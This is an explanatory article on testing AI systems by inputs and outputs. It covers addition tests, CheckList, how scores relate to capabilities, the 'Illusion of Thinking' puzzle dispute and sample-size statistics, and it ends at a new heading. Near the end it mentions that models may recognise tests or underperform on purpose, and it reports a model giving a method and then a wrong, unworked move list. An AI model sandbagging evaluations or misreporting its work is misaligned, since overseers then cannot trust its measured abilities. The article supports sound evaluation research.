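# Testing AI systems on specified skills: what input-output tests show and where they mislead

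## What is an input-output test of a specified skill?

In an input-output test of a specified skill, or skill test for short, a tester names a skill, gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system inputs that call for it, and scores only the outputs. Most of the percentages that AI companies publish when they release a model come from such tests. Because the tester doesn't need access to the inside of the system, the same test works on a model whose maker keeps its design secret, on models with very different designs, or on a person whose result can serve as a comparison. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, also uses only outputs, but it doesn't specify a particular skill.

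Most AI systems tested today are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer a written input, called a prompt.

### The steps of a skill test

In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to know whether a language model can add whole numbers. The tester writes a test of 200 items, and the model gets 188 of them right, or 94%.

The tester first has to define "adding." In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to write down a precise definition of what they mean to measure before they run any tests, and to note what the definition leaves out. For addition, the tester must decide whether the model has to handle negative numbers, sums of more than two numbers or numbers spelled out in words, and whether it may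 use a calculator. Suppose the tester settles on two non-negative whole numbers written in digits, with no calculator.

The tester must next define the allowed inputs and outputs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. Here an input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, which gives 100 million possible ordered pairs, and an output is one whole number. A task family is the whole range of cases that a claim is about, and the test items are a sample of it. The family has 100 million members if the tester claims only that the model can add numbers up to 9,999, but it is infinite if the claim is that the model can add in general.

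An item is one question, prompt or problem in a test, and the tester needs 200 of them. A program can draw them at random, but most of the numbers will have four digits, because nine in ten of the numbers from 0 to 9,999 do. Only about two items in 200 will pair numbers that are both below 1,000. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, avoided this problem in a real addition test by fixing the length first. They generated 100 sums of two random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, which gave 10,000 sums for each model. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results are useful mainly as a worked example. Every model that could not run code lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and at 20 digits most already made a noticeable share of errors. GPT-5 did better on long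 numbers when their length was a multiple of three, probably because it splits strings of digits into groups of three before processing them. A tester who stopped at four digits and one who went on to a hundred would have published very different addition scores for the same model.

Items can also be bad for reasons unrelated to their range. One is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data, which may let the model recall an answer it could not have worked out. Random arithmetic problems are fairly safe from this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports searching the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and finding 17 of them, or 0.8%. The search covered only two ways of writing each sum, so it would have missed others.

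A shortcut is a feature of the test items that allows right answers without the skill in question. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a likely shortcut in arithmetic. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose each digit before working out the columns further right. The models in that study looked only one column ahead to guess whether there would be a carry. This works for 147 + 291 but not for 147 + 255, where the middle column adds up to 9 and carries only if the units column does. Most sums of two random numbers don't have this problem, so a model can score well with this method. Carries are harder to predict when there are four numbers to add, and accuracy drops.

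Once the items are ready, the tester runs the model in a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its memory and collects its outputs. For addition, the harness can be very simple. Bie and colleagues put each pair of numbers into the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." and stored the reply. But the harness can change the result considerably. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum and made far fewer mistakes, though it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise notes that testing an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps, means testing the model and its harness together.

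One run may not be enough, either, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. NAAIMES points out that outputs vary even when the tester sets that randomness to zero, for instance because the company serving the model processes several requests in one batch. Evaluators therefore often allow several attempts, or trials, at each item.

Sums are almost trivial to grade. Bie and colleagues remove the commas from a reply, find the run of digits closest to the true sum, and count the item as right if the two match exactly. If the true sum is 1234, the reply "1,234" passes. "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" also passes, though it settles on a wrong answer, while "1 234" fails because of the space, though it is right. Freer outputs are harder to grade. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking item after it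 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Where many answers are acceptable, testers often use a second language model to grade them against a written marking scheme. NAAIMES says such graders should be checked against human markers on a sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

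Finally, the tester averages the item scores. Each item counts as 1 or 0, so 188 passes out of 200 items give a score of 0.94. If there are several trials per item, the tester must also decide what counts as success. If trials are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them will pass all three of three trials about 42% of the time and at least one of the three about 98% of the time. Anthropic recommends measuring how often every trial passes for products that customers expect to work every time, and how often at least one passes for tools where one good solution is enough.

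The average score doesn't show which kinds of problems a model gets wrong. In a random draw of 200 pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, about 15 will need a carry out of every column when added. A model that got only those wrong would score 92 or 93%, almost the same as a model with 12 errors scattered across the test. Anyone who wanted to fix the models or know when to trust them would need to tell the two apart.

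### From software testing to shared benchmarks

Software engineers tested programs by their outputs long before anyone tested language models this way. In black-box testing, also known as specification-based testing, the tester chooses inputs and checks whether the outputs match a statement of what the program should do, without reading the code. To choose inputs well, testers sort the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each class and some at the boundaries between classes. For an addition program, they might try sums with and without carries, a sum that includes a zero, and 9,999 + 1. Even a single wrong answer counts as a bug that has to be fixed.

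Machine-learning researchers continued to ignore the internals when testing, but they usually had no specification to work from. Nobody can write rules that determine, for every possible sentence, whether its writer is pleased or annoyed, so people train a model on examples instead. Researchers set aside some of their labelled examples, trained the model on the rest, and reported the share of the held-out examples that it got right. This practice led to the benchmark, a fixed, shared collection of items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks for language models generally have no training set of their own, because they are meant for models that haven't been trained specially for them. This is hard to guarantee once a benchmark is published. In July 2026 NIST, the United States standards agency, launched an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers,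 as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes.

The purpose of testing changed between software testing and AI benchmarks. Software testers look for failures and are glad to find them. With a benchmark, the result is a success rate, and 94% can look good no matter what failures make up the other 6%.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to bring back the software tester's attitude. They objected that held-out examples share the biases of the training examples, so accuracy on them may overstate how well a model will do elsewhere, and that a single figure does not show where the model goes wrong. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are linguistic abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names, and the columns are three types of test. The systems they tested included Google's commercial service for judging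 whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, as it stood in November 2019.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases aimed at one behaviour. In one such test, a program filled in a template to produce negative sentences like "I didn't love the food", and Google's sentiment analysis service got 76.4% of them wrong. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the service's classification in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not raise its sentiment score, but additions like this raised the score appreciably in 34.6% of cases.

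The invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because the tester compares two outputs with each other. They also work for addition, where 347 + 258 and 258 + 347 must give the same answer, and raising either number by one must raise the answer by one.

A template produces hundreds of near-identical sentences, so a failure rate such as 76.4% describes one narrow pattern and is weak evidence of how often the service erred on real customers' texts. The tests are good at exposing weaknesses that an average hides. BERT, a research model that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained a negation. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", it failed 84.8% of the time. The move from films to flights may explain part of that gap, but the sentences are so simple that it is hard to believe the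 model understands negation.

CheckList also helped people who already tested seriously. Microsoft's sentiment-analysis team, whose product had been through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners had two hours each to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who used CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 bugs of at least moderate severity, compared with 2.2 for those who worked without them. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) later adapted CheckList's input changes to large language models. Passing a test proves less than failing one. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that when commercial services passed their simple fairness checks, this showed only that the services were not unfair enough to fail them.

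### Single-purpose and general-purpose systems

A sentiment classifier is well suited to input-output testing because it does one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes three features that help evaluators test such systems. First, the target is clear. If developers trained a system to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, the tester can measure how often its predictions come true. Second, the inputs are bounded. The system receives only loan applications, so a good sample of them represents everything it will encounter. Third, results are repeatable, because a second evaluator with the same inputs, expected outputs and scoring rule can get the same figure.

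General-purpose models make each of these conditions harder to meet. Their basic training is to predict the next word, a task few people care about for its own sake, so evaluators have to choose what to test. They usually choose capabilities, things a model can reliably do across a range of cases, such as reasoning, and use sets of multiple-choice questions as proxies for them. The inputs can be any text. Behaviour also changes with the prompt, further training and the surrounding software, all of which differ from one use to the next.

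Evaluators can still recover much of the repeatability by fixing and publishing the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of trials, as NAAIMES asks them to, although the result then applies to that set-up and another may behave differently. They can also recover a clear target and boundary by naming a narrow enough skill. Adding two numbers up to 9,999 is as well defined a task for a chatbot as for a pocket calculator. But the tester chose that boundary, and the chatbot's users don't know about it. They will type in sums with twenty digits, sums buried in a question about tax, and requests unrelated to arithmetic. A test on loan applications covers the loan model's whole job, while a score of 94% on addition covers only a small part of the chatbot's.

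Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) describes a change from testing a model on one specialised task to creating ever more tasks for products that their makers advertise as general-purpose. Some collections now contain hundreds of tasks. When Google announced its model Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90% under the heading "general". The score came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

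## How does a test score differ from a capability?

A test score records how a system did on particular items, with a particular prompt, harness and scoring rule, whereas a capability is what the system can reliably do across a task family under suitable conditions. If a model gets 188 of 200 sums right, it scored 94%. Whether it can add also depends on how it would do on sums outside the test, and with a different prompt, more room for its answer or a second attempt. When Google put the word "general" above a score from one benchmark, it went from reporting a test result to making a claim about the model's capability.

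Getting from the score to the capability takes some theory of how the two are connected. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that most evaluators rely on such a theory without stating it. By reporting an average, they treat every item as equally informative and assume that a model's errors are random, so that the errors cancel out if there are enough items. Psychologists make a similar assumption about people, for whom it is roughly reasonable. For language models, Jo and Wilson argue, the relation looks more like this:

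observed result = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Adding items to a test averages out random error but doesn't correct for a prompt that misleads the model in the same way every time. If an awkward prompt lowers a model's score by ten percentage points on 200 items, it will lower the score by about ten points on 20,000.

### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

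Hernández-Orallo distinguished evaluation by task from evaluation by ability in *AI Evaluation* (2014), before large language models existed. The distinction became the subtitle of the journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016).

Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system performs a specific task, usually by averaging its results over a set of problems. It is the right approach for an engineer who needs a machine for one job. But success at the task may reveal little about the machine in general, because its designers may have built in the knowledge that the task requires. Hernández-Orallo remarks that such cases evaluate the researchers more than the system. For example, the credit for the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov belongs to the team that built it.

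Ability-oriented evaluation suits systems that will face tasks nobody prepared them for. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Testers cannot observe this property directly, so they have to infer it from tasks that seem to require it. He uses a competition for planning programs to show how doing a task well differs from having an ability. The programs plan well, but the researchers have already decided that the problem calls for planning. A system with planning as an ability would have to recognise for itself that a new problem needs a plan.

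In the OECD chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo gives evidence that performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on others. Computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to match them at the board game Go, and the programs that succeeded used completely different methods. The chapter also distinguishes skills, such as programming in Python, which people learn and may forget, from abilities, the more basic capacities that allow people to acquire skills.

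The line between the two kinds of evaluation is blurry in practice. An ability test still consists of tasks, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that one can move gradually from narrow classes of tasks to broad ones. Evaluators of language models use the word "capability" for anything on that scale, from adding two numbers below 10,000 to reasoning in general. A low score also doesn't necessarily show that an ability is missing, because an ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving requires spatial ability, but a person with excellent spatial ability may fail a driving test because they don't know the road signs.

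*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, warns that when a system works across many settings, evaluators who measure only task performance may record isolated successes and miss the competences that let the system cope with variation and change. The table below applies this distinction to skill tests and capability evaluations.

| | Skill test | Capability evaluation |
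|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator specifies | A skill, the allowed inputs, a harness and a scoring rule | A task family, the conditions that count as suitable, and how reliable the system must be |
| What the evaluator samples | Items | Items, and also prompts, settings, tools and repeated attempts |
| What the evaluator infers | How often this system, set up this way, gets items like these right | What the system can reliably do across the task family |
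| What counts against the claim | Wrong outputs on similar items in the same set-up | Failures that remain after the evaluator has removed other causes, or successes that depend on contamination or a shortcut |

### What it means to say that a model "can" do something

Since the early 20th century, many philosophers have held that a person can do something provided they would do it if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

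Harding and Sharadin arrive at this definition by finding fault with simpler ones. One success isn't enough, because a program that prints random text will occasionally print 57 after the question "What is 23 + 34?" Reliable success isn't enough either. Suppose the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model will be right every time without doing any addition. They compare this to a man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but has seen all of these vases before and remembers their labels.

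"Trying" is meant to exclude such coincidences, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. A model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as replacing "+" with "plus". The model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the first part. These checks resemble CheckList's, but here they determine whether an output counts as an attempt, and a wrong answer can still count as one.

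The two-part test is too coarse to distinguish adding from multiplying. A model that multiplied the numbers and answered 782 would also change its answer when 23 became 24 and keep it when "+" became "plus". To tell which operation the model is using, the tester has to compare how well each one predicts its answers. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about rival explanations in general, and add that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

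"Reliably" means that the model succeeds across a range of items, but there is no fixed percentage. A bank would want a model that adds correctly almost every time, while someone worried about hate speech may care if a model produces it even once. The model only needs to succeed reliably, when it tries, under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and a way of choosing output words. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator should therefore look for the conditions that suit each one, even if that means giving them different prompts.

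Developers train chatbots with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbots then produce hate speech much less often. Yet an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Harding and Sharadin's analysis explains this: the feedback training made the model less likely to try to produce hate speech but left its capability to do so mostly intact.

But suppose the refusal training worked so perfectly that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability. On the conditional analysis, the model might still have the ability, because it could be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a nervous dancer who might be unable to dance because any attempt makes her flail about.

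Harding and Sharadin reply by borrowing an amendment. A model can do X only if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would normally result in its doing X. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This deals with the perfectly trained model, since it has almost no chance of producing such text. It also makes ability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how unlikely an action can be before it no longer counts as available. That seems acceptable for testing. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden capability should be able to point to some prompt or setting that brings it out.

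A more practical worry is that the analysis makes it easy to excuse failure. Harding and Sharadin's protocol tells evaluators to discard outputs that aren't attempts. If a model refuses 190 out of 200 sums and gets the other ten right, it has a perfect record on its attempts, but it would be rash to conclude that it can add. They concede that the evidence gets weaker as evaluators discard more outputs, and they ask evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, so that failures can't be labelled non-attempts afterwards.

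### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky used "competence" for what a speaker knows about a language and "performance" for what the speaker actually says, including slips and interruptions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied the distinction to experiments that compare people with machines. People and machines may get different results because they work under different constraints, even if they have the same competence. For example, people see fine detail only near the centre of their field of view, while a machine that receives a whole image at full resolution has no such limit. Firestone suggested imposing similar constraints on both, or adapting the task to each.

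Developmental psychologists have long argued that a young child may fail a test because it demands something besides the ability in question, such as understanding a complicated instruction. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, tested how much such demands matter for language models by measuring the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. For grammar, the more demanding method is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. The less demanding one is to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. They made comparable changes to tests of analogies, reflective reasoning and word prediction. The more demanding method gave lower scores in all four areas, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

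Those models are now old, and today's best systems are unlikely to have trouble with a question about grammar. Other demands now matter more. A test may require a very long answer in an exact format, or require the model to keep working when it could stop. Jo and Wilson note that models with a reasoning mode, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can use more or less computation on an item. They propose estimating each model's tendency to use computation separately from its ability, because a model that stops early can get the same score as one that works for a long time and fails.

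### Ten sums at once, or ten tries at one

A score also depends on how much work the tester packs into an item and on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of each other. A tester puts ten additions into one item and marks the item as right only if all ten answers are right. The expected score is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

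The model's ability to add has not changed. The 95% measures how well it adds two numbers, while the 60% measures how often it completes a list of ten sums without a mistake. Both are useful, but it would be wrong to report the 60% as the model's accuracy at adding.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

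1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

The 10% figure applies to someone who asks once. The 65% figure applies to someone who can run the model ten times and recognise a correct answer, for instance with a program that checks each one. Without a way to pick out the right answer, the user has ten answers, of which nine are probably wrong. The 65% is also useful to a safety evaluator if a misuser could keep trying until something worked.

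The calculation assumes that the model has a 10% chance of solving the particular problem, which an average of 10% over a whole test doesn't guarantee. A model that always solves one item in ten and never solves the others will still score 10% after ten attempts at each. High success over many attempts is evidence of capability only if the answers are hard to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses will include the right answer about 94% of the time.

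Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's best performance. Evaluators may allow repeated attempts, rewrite prompts, give examples, allow tools or train the model further. Harding and Sharadin think these methods work in different ways. Examples in the prompt may help because they show the model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it attempts the task. If a few examples raise a score from 20% to 90%, the model probably scored low because it misunderstood the task. Further training is harder to interpret because it changes the model, although Harding and Sharadin suggest that a capability that appears after very little training was probably already there.

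### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, set off a public argument about how to interpret models' failures. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

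The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now long out of date. Each had to write out a complete list of moves, and a program checked every move. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero. Around the same point, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were still well below their output limits. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

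#### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors, so it is best to consider its points one by one.

Lawsen estimated that a move takes about ten tokens, the small chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. At that rate, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000. Most of the models were limited to 64,000, so failure on 13 or more disks was not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes from their results. They also pointed out that accuracy starts to drop at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255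 moves.

Some models didn't attempt the long solutions. Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, repeated the Hanoi test in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. Chan argued that this explains why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. On the conditional analysis, many of these outputs would not count as attempts, so they would be poor evidence of inability. This explanation can't account for models that worked through eight disks and made mistakes on the way.

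Those failures have another explanation, which follows from the arithmetic of ten sums in one item. A model that gets each Hanoi move right 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, would solve five disks in 80% of attempts, seven in 41%, eight in 17% and ten in less than 0.1%. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. DeepSeek-R1 actually solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts. If its attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

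*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides evidence for this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and the number of moves required varied. The disks had random labels so that models couldn't recall a published solution. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. A good fit doesn't exclude other causes. Shojaee and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same move in both puzzles. They also showed that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, so that randomness can't fully explain the collapse.

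#### Unsolvable puzzles and short ones

In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues' paper says the boat holds three people, but Lawsen and Chan both noticed that the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs. If the experimenters used that boat, they marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. A commenter on Chan's post noticed that the paper's appendix could also mean they used a larger boat. Shojaee and colleagues have now dropped the cases with six or more pairs.

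Shojaee and colleagues' remaining evidence from River Crossing is harder to dismiss. The models mostly failed with just three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. Neither output limits nor rare slips can explain failure on such a short solution. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would complete it 93% of the time, and to fail 95% of the time, it would have to get about one move in four wrong. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data contained few examples. If so, the models had a real weakness on this puzzle, but it was due more to unfamiliarity than to size.

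Size is a bad measure of difficulty in these puzzles. In River Crossing, if the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross by repeatedly sending two pairs over and bringing one back. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs but did much worse on Hanoi, and that some medium-sized puzzles were harder than large ones. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks, which are always solvable and don't need very long answers. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and again found that performance fell sharply as the puzzles grew. It notes that errors on single moves compound quickly in Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the length of the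 solution.

#### Should the models have been allowed to write code?

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Chan thinks this is the more sensible test, since he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error himself and would write a script. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. Programs for Hanoi are also common on the web, so a model might reproduce one from memory.

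Both sides have a point, because they are interested in different capabilities. The original test fairly tests whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps exactly, without tools. The models of early 2025 couldn't do this reliably, and Shojaee and colleagues usefully showed that supplying the method didn't help. But this result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, and it gives little support to the broader claim about reasoning. A test of whether a system can solve Hanoi puzzles by any means should let it write code. Evaluators face a similar choice about what to include in the system when they pick a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

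### When failure is evidence of inability

How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable system would fail in the same way. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing that quantifies this. A test-taker who has the required skill still gets an item wrong with probability *s* (a slip), and one who lacks it gets the item right with probability *g* (a guess). A test-taker without the skill is therefore (1 − *g*)/*s* times as likely to answer wrongly as one with it.

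If lucky guesses are practically impossible, a model that can't add is 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely to fail a single sum as the model that adds correctly 95% of the time. On an item with ten sums, which the capable model fails 40% of the time, the ratio is only 2.5. After five independent failures, the ratio is 3.2 million for single sums and about 100 for ten-sum items. A tester who wants to show that a model can't add should therefore use short items, even though long ones will produce a more dramatic score.

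These ratios multiply only if the failures are independent. If the scoring program rejects every answer that contains a comma, a thousand rejected answers provide no more evidence than one. The same is true of an unsolvable puzzle, a prompt that the model misreads every time, or a refusal. More items won't help in such cases, so the tester has to read the outputs and find out why the model failed, changing one thing at a time. If a model fails to list the moves for eight disks but can list the next ten moves from any position, the length of the answer probably caused the failure. If it makes illegal moves even when the tester asks for a single one, it probably lacks the skill.

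It is also easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. If a capability requires reliable success under some set of suitable conditions, an evaluator can establish it by finding one such set. To establish inability, the evaluator would have to rule out every such set, and there is always another prompt to try. The strength of a negative result therefore depends on how thorough the search was. One failed prompt is weak evidence of inability, and failure after weeks of elicitation by people who wanted the model to succeed is much stronger evidence. Even a long run of failures can mislead, though, because models may recognise that they are being tested or underperform on purpose.

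Showing that a model can't do something is easier if the claim is about one particular use. Harding and Sharadin give the example of customer-service systems in which the company has already written the prompt and users can only choose questions from a fixed menu. An evaluator doesn't have to search through every possible prompt. If the model keeps giving wrong answers to the questions on the menu, it can't do that job as the company has set it up, even if it might do better with a different prompt.

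## What can a finite test prove about cases it did not include?

When users can choose only from a fixed menu of questions, a tester can try every one. Most task families are far too large for that. The 200 items in the hypothetical addition test came from 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so the tester left out 99.9998% of the family. What the result proves about the remaining pairs depends on how the tester chose the items and what the tester wants to claim. A few hundred items are enough for a fairly precise claim about average accuracy, but showing that the model never makes a mistake may take almost all 100 million.

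### What random sampling guarantees

Suppose the tester drew the 200 sums independently and at random, and let *p* be the model's true accuracy over the whole family. Each item is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "right" with probability *p*. The share of right answers in *n* tosses will typically miss *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which statisticians call the standard error. The tester doesn't know *p*, so the observed 0.94 has to stand in for it:

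√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.0168, or about 1.7 percentage points.

In about 95% of such tests, the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 94% plus or minus 3.3 points, or roughly 90.7% to 97.3%. The "95%" means that if many testers each drew their own 200 sums and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. This formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as scores approach 100%. A more careful formula gives 89.8% to 96.5% here.

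The size of the family doesn't appear in the formula, so the interval would be just as narrow if there were a thousand times as many possible sums. The tester also doesn't have to assume anything about how the model works. But halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of one point would take about 2,200.

The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the test items. Both numbers are below 1,000 in only 1% of the possible pairs. A model that got all of those pairs wrong and 95% of the others right would have a true accuracy of 94%. The tester's interval would be correct, but a shopkeeper who added only numbers below 1,000 would get a wrong answer every time.

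This condition is hard to meet with published benchmarks because people usually write or collect the items instead of drawing them at random from a defined family. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the items in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across a larger population of similar questions). If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy on the 200 sums is exactly 94%, with no margin of error. The 3.3-point margin applies only when the tester treats the items as a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Most claims people want to make need the wider interval, but it assumes a population of "similar" questions, and with hand-written items nobody can say exactly what that population is.

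### When the model makes no mistakes

A model that gets 300 out of 300 items right could still fail on others, so the standard-error formula's margin of zero is too small. A better approach is to calculate how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score becomes very unlikely. A model with failure rate *q* gets 300 independent items right with probability (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *q* ≈ 0.0099. If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

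For *n* items, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. After 50 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

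*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a system that translates ordinary language into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.5%. The paper sensibly limits this claim to cases from the same mixture of prompts and models.

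A perfect score is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. In safety tests, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs, ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful output, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Kaur also calculates that with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, a result with no harmful outputs is almost 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates.

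The same arithmetic applies when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate could still be nearly 3%, and at that rate someone who tries 25 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied statistical tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is sufficient, which can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

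All these figures assume that the trials are independent, so 300 sentences from one CheckList template can't be counted as 300 trials.

### Testing in several environments

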